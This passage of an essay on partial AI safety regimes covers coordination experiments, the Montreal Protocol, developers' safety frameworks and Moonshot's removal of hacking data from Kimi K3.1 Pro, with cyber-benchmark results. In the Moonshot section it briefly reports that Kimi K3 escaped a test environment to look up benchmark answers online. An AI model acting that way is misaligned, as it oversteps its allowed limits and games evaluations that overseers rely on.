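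In the first round, 31% of students chose 7 and only 2% chose 1. The experimenters announced the lowest number after each round, and the students lowered their choices in response. By the tenth round, 72% chose 1. The students were afraid that someone else would choose low, and in a group of 15 somebody always did. Greed cannot explain the decline, because nobody could gain from a low number in the group.

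Pairs of students who stayed together for the whole experiment did far better than large groups, and most settled on 7. If a rule forced 13 members of a group of 15 to choose 7, the lowest number would depend only on the other two, who would face the same payoffs as a pair. A rule can therefore turn a problem that large groups fail to solve into one that pairs usually solve, even though payoffs still depend on the group's lowest number. The three companies at the frontier are closer in number to a pair than to a group of 15, but more developers are a few months behind them.

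In an experiment published in 2006, Roberto Weber started with pairs and added people a few at a time until each group had 12, showing newcomers what the group had done so far. Some of these groups kept their effort high at full size, though others collapsed. Groups that began with 12 members all fell to the lowest effort level. An agreement among a few careful developers that later admits others may therefore have a better chance of succeeding than one that has to include everybody from the start.

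When contributions add up, one low contributor does less damage. John Ledyard's 1995 survey reports that in the standard experiment of this type, people begin by giving roughly half of what would be best for the group and give less as the rounds go on. They give less because they earn more by free riding, so a rule that binds some members adds those members' contributions to the total but leaves the others' incentive to free ride in place.

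Threshold experiments are closer to an agreement to stay below a dangerous level of capability. In a 2012 experiment by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, groups of ten could contribute up to 200 chips in total and had to contribute 150 to avert a loss for everybody. Players could first announce targets and make non-binding pledges. Most groups averted the loss when they knew the threshold. When they knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, contributions fell so far that the loss was almost inevitable. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. In a 2014 study, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range step by step, and cooperation returned once the range was small enough.

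People contribute differently to a shared target when they do not know the deadline. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, put 246 people into 41 groups of six. Each person had 40 units of money and could give 0, 2 or 4 in every round. A group that failed to collect 120 units by the end faced a 90% chance of losing everything its members had kept. When the game lasted exactly ten rounds, more than 65% of groups succeeded, usually at the last moment. When it could end at random after any round from the eighth onward, players gave earlier, reached the target by round eight on average, and succeeded about as often. When it could end from the sixth round onward, success appeared to fall. Uncertainty also made contributions more unequal, and successful groups were the ones whose members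 gave more after the others had given.

AI developers don't know where the dangerous level lies or when somebody will reach it. The experiments suggest that uncertainty about the level is worse for cooperation, and that tests that locate the danger more precisely could help an agreement more than further warnings about how terrible a catastrophe would be. Students playing for small sums are an imperfect model of companies. Companies can talk to one another and watch what the others do, which should help them cooperate, but they may also win a market by defecting, which the students could not.

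### The Montreal Protocol and smallpox

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then used in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members agreed to ban imports of these chemicals from countries that stayed out, and later to restrict trade in products that contained them. A country outside the treaty would thus lose more customers and suppliers with each new member. Barrett argues in his work on environmental treaties that these trade limits produced tipping, because once enough countries had joined, the others were better off joining too. In 1990, the members also created a fund to cover poorer countries' costs, and China and India joined within two years. Every country has since ratified the treaty.

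Smallpox was a true weakest-link problem. When the World Health Organization intensified its eradication campaign in 1967, the disease was endemic in about 30 countries, and any one of them could have undone the effort. The countries with the last cases were poor and had other urgent diseases to fight. Rich countries had little smallpox left but were still paying for vaccination and border checks, which cost the United States alone around $150 million a year, so they had good reason to help pay for eradication elsewhere. The campaign cost about $300 million, roughly a third of it from international sources, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

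Partial success was valuable even against smallpox. Countries that stopped the disease protected their own people from it long before 1977. Only the savings from ending vaccination depended on the last country stopping it too.

AI policy has some of the same tools. The closest parallel to the Montreal trade limits is the European Union's AI Act, which makes access to a large market conditional on safety duties. A country could escape the Montreal limits by joining the treaty. American export controls on chips look similar, but a Chinese developer that adopted every safety practice in use at Anthropic would still be unable to buy the most advanced American chips. The controls may slow such a developer down, but they give it no reason to become more careful. A government could offer some computing power in exchange for outside evaluation, although this would also help the developer advance.

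Covered developers could give away their safety tests and misuse filters, a cheap equivalent to paying the holdouts. This would help developers who lack the means to be careful but do little about those who don't want to be. A careless AI developer may be earning money from what others want it to restrict, whereas no country profited from harboring smallpox. The Montreal Protocol also benefited from substitutes for CFCs that chemical companies could sell, but nobody has a comparable substitute for a more capable model.

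### The spread of safety frameworks

Safety frameworks have spread further among AI developers than any other practice. A safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its models for catastrophic abilities and responding when it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first ones to September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Twelve of the twenty have done so.

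Chinese companies have been slower to make and fulfill safety commitments. Zhipu, now better known as Z.ai, was the only one to sign at Seoul, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Zhipu and two later Chinese signatories, MiniMax and 01.AI, among the companies that had not published a framework. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments. It notes that, outside this group of companies, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks.

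The most recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on evidence collected up to June 3. Their grades for safety frameworks follow.

| Developer | Published framework | Grade for framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ |
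| Google DeepMind | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- |
| xAI | Yes | D |
| Z.ai | No | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | F |
| Mistral | No full framework | F |

Publication has therefore spread through the leading American companies but little further. Mistral, which is French and so subject to the strictest AI law in force, received the lowest overall score of the nine. Nationality explains less than it appears to from the table, because the three companies with a failing overall grade were one American, one Chinese and one European.

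A published framework can also commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve that existed at the time and found commitments so vague that readers could not predict what a company would do or tell afterward whether it had kept its word. The median score was about 18%. A company could triple that, to 54%, by adopting every good practice already in use at some competitor.

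Companies' own accounts of their practice are unreliable. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded the frameworks of Anthropic and xAI as substantially implemented, based on the companies' survey answers. The following July, the institute's reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a release decision, and they saw no sign of a meaningful safety team.

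Developers that adopt each other's practices can also weaken them together. Anthropic has dropped its unconditional promise to pause, and according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided similar pledges, some of them citing competitors. The institute also notes that the five American companies published fuller frameworks as deadlines under American and European law approached, so some of what looks like a spreading norm is preparation for legal duties.

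Chinese developers may be adopting other precautions faster than they are adopting frameworks. In August 2026, Z.ai temporarily withheld the weights of GLM-5.3, citing safety reasons. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly done so before. Z.ai also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but the screening protects only Z.ai's own service, not copies that others download.

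Such cases are still rare. Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, an article on Chinese AI safety for a Russian security site, reports that only nine of 857 model releases came with a public risk assessment before launch, though many of the 857 were probably too weak to need one. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Developers' private incentives would produce this pattern, since a crime committed with a company's model could embarrass it next month, while loss of control still seems remote to many companies.

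### Moonshot and the hacking data

When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it deliberately made the model worse at hacking, although no American law required this. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company had noticed its model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as later training expanded, without being deliberately trained to hack. The skill came from security material in the general training data and security tasks in the trial-and-error training. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

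Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system, with the software's defenses switched on. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code chosen by an attacker. Moonshot produced these results itself, including those for a rival model from DeepSeek.

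| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the hacking material left in | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Maier calls the result more modest than the company made it sound, and points out that an 81% success rate is high for a model meant for anyone to download.

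If Moonshot had left the hacking material in, its model would have been the best free tool of the three for this kind of attack. After the cut, a criminal does slightly better with DeepSeek's model, whose weights are also open. Against criminals, the cut therefore only kept the least guarded option from getting worse by about five percentage points. Anyone who has suitable data can also try to train the skill back in.

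Moonshot seems to have given up little by its restraint. On a test of programming agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, almost level with the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. In Kunreuther and Heal's terms, c was low, and developers need little encouragement to take precautions that sacrifice so little. The case is much weaker evidence of whether Moonshot would delay a model for months. Outsiders can use the released version through Moonshot's apps and programming interface, but only Moonshot has the version with the hacking material left in, so nobody else can confirm how much the removal achieved.

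AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot's stated aim was not to publish weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This standard depends on what the leading companies release, so the limit on Moonshot's open models rises as those companies release better hacking models. If a rule stopped them from doing so, Moonshot would have to hold its open models at that level too, for as long as it kept to its principle.

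Several other motives could explain the decision. A week before the launch, China proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict tools for finding software flaws. Moonshot must have removed the data during training, before the government published its draft, so the draft could have influenced the decision only if the company knew about it in advance. Moonshot was also in trouble with Washington. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, had accused it of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable and of having access to restricted Nvidia chips. Constantin recalls that in August, K3 had escaped from a test environment to look up the answers to a benchmark online. Moonshot was also reportedly planning to sell shares to the public,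 and a company doing so would want to look responsible.

These motives have different consequences for partial regimes. If Moonshot was following the example of Anthropic, which held back Mythos Preview in April, then the leaders' conduct influences developers that the leaders' governments cannot regulate. If it was anticipating a Chinese law, then a second partial regime produced the restraint, which will last as long as Beijing wants it. If it feared American sanctions, the effect would be closer to that of the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, provided that careful behavior does reduce the risk of sanctions. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and Moonshot may have had all of these motives.

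### Stepping stones and complacency

Some people who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence still support weak rules because they hope these will lead to strong ones. To enforce a stricter law, a government must know who can train dangerous models and must employ people who can evaluate safety tests. It can gain that knowledge and staff while enforcing a law that only requires developers to submit documents. Mandatory incident reports might also reveal a frightening failure that persuades legislators to act.

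Official testers can already assess models from developers that a rule doesn't cover. On July 23, a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its hacking skills. Neither government had authority over Moonshot, but the testers needed only access to the model and staff who had learned to run such tests, largely on American companies' models.

International rules on CFCs grew stricter in stages. Governments signed a convention in 1985 that set no binding limits, then agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to halve CFC use. In 1990 they decided to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases lost support instead. The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and Japan and Russia refused new targets when the first ones expired. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, Kyoto did not restrict trade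 with countries that stayed out, which may explain part of the difference.

Psychologists have studied a small-scale version of this, in which people who agree to a minor request may become more likely to agree to a larger one. Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined the available experiments in 1983 and found mixed results, with some showing the opposite effect. The experiments tested individuals rather than legislatures, so they are weak evidence about regulation in any case, and they don't support the idea that weak rules automatically lead to strong ones.

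Complacency is the opposite danger. Once a law exists, opponents of a stronger one can say that the problem has been dealt with. New York's RAISE Act illustrates the risk. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban and brought the law into line with California's weaker one, so California's law limited New York's as well as serving as its model. On the other hand, Amodei, whose company supported the state transparency laws, now argues that they are not enough, an argument he could not have made if nobody had passed them.

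A law that makes companies follow their own safety plans can also encourage them to promise less. Under California's rules, a company risks a penalty if it falls short of its plan, and a plan that promises little is easier to meet.

Whether a weak rule delays a strong one depends on what the alternatives were. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, is skeptical of AI regulation in general but supports narrow laws against catastrophic risks. He finds it puzzling that writers who believe AI could kill thousands or millions of people so often oppose the targeted bills that are proposed. Supporting such a bill has little downside when no stronger one is competing with it. The downside is greater when campaigners have limited time and money, and when the danger may be near. The ozone treaties took seven years to get from a convention without limits to agreement on the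 1996 deadline, while Amodei's worry in September was about what AI agents might do within six to twelve months.

Partial rules can also protect the companies that helped to write them. The White House finished its framework for reviewing frontier models on August 1 and showed it only to selected companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were generally left out of the conversations about it. Advocates who asked the White House to publish the framework argued that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories. The state laws are less open to this criticism because their main duties do not apply to companies with little revenue.

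A rule that protected incumbents by keeping newcomers out might lower the risk of catastrophe, because in Gan's model a race between two companies is less dangerous than a race among three. It would also reduce competition and concentrate power. Keeping the standard secret is harder to defend on safety grounds, because developers outside the White House review cannot copy a standard they are not allowed to read, and neither can a foreign government that might have adopted it for its own companies.
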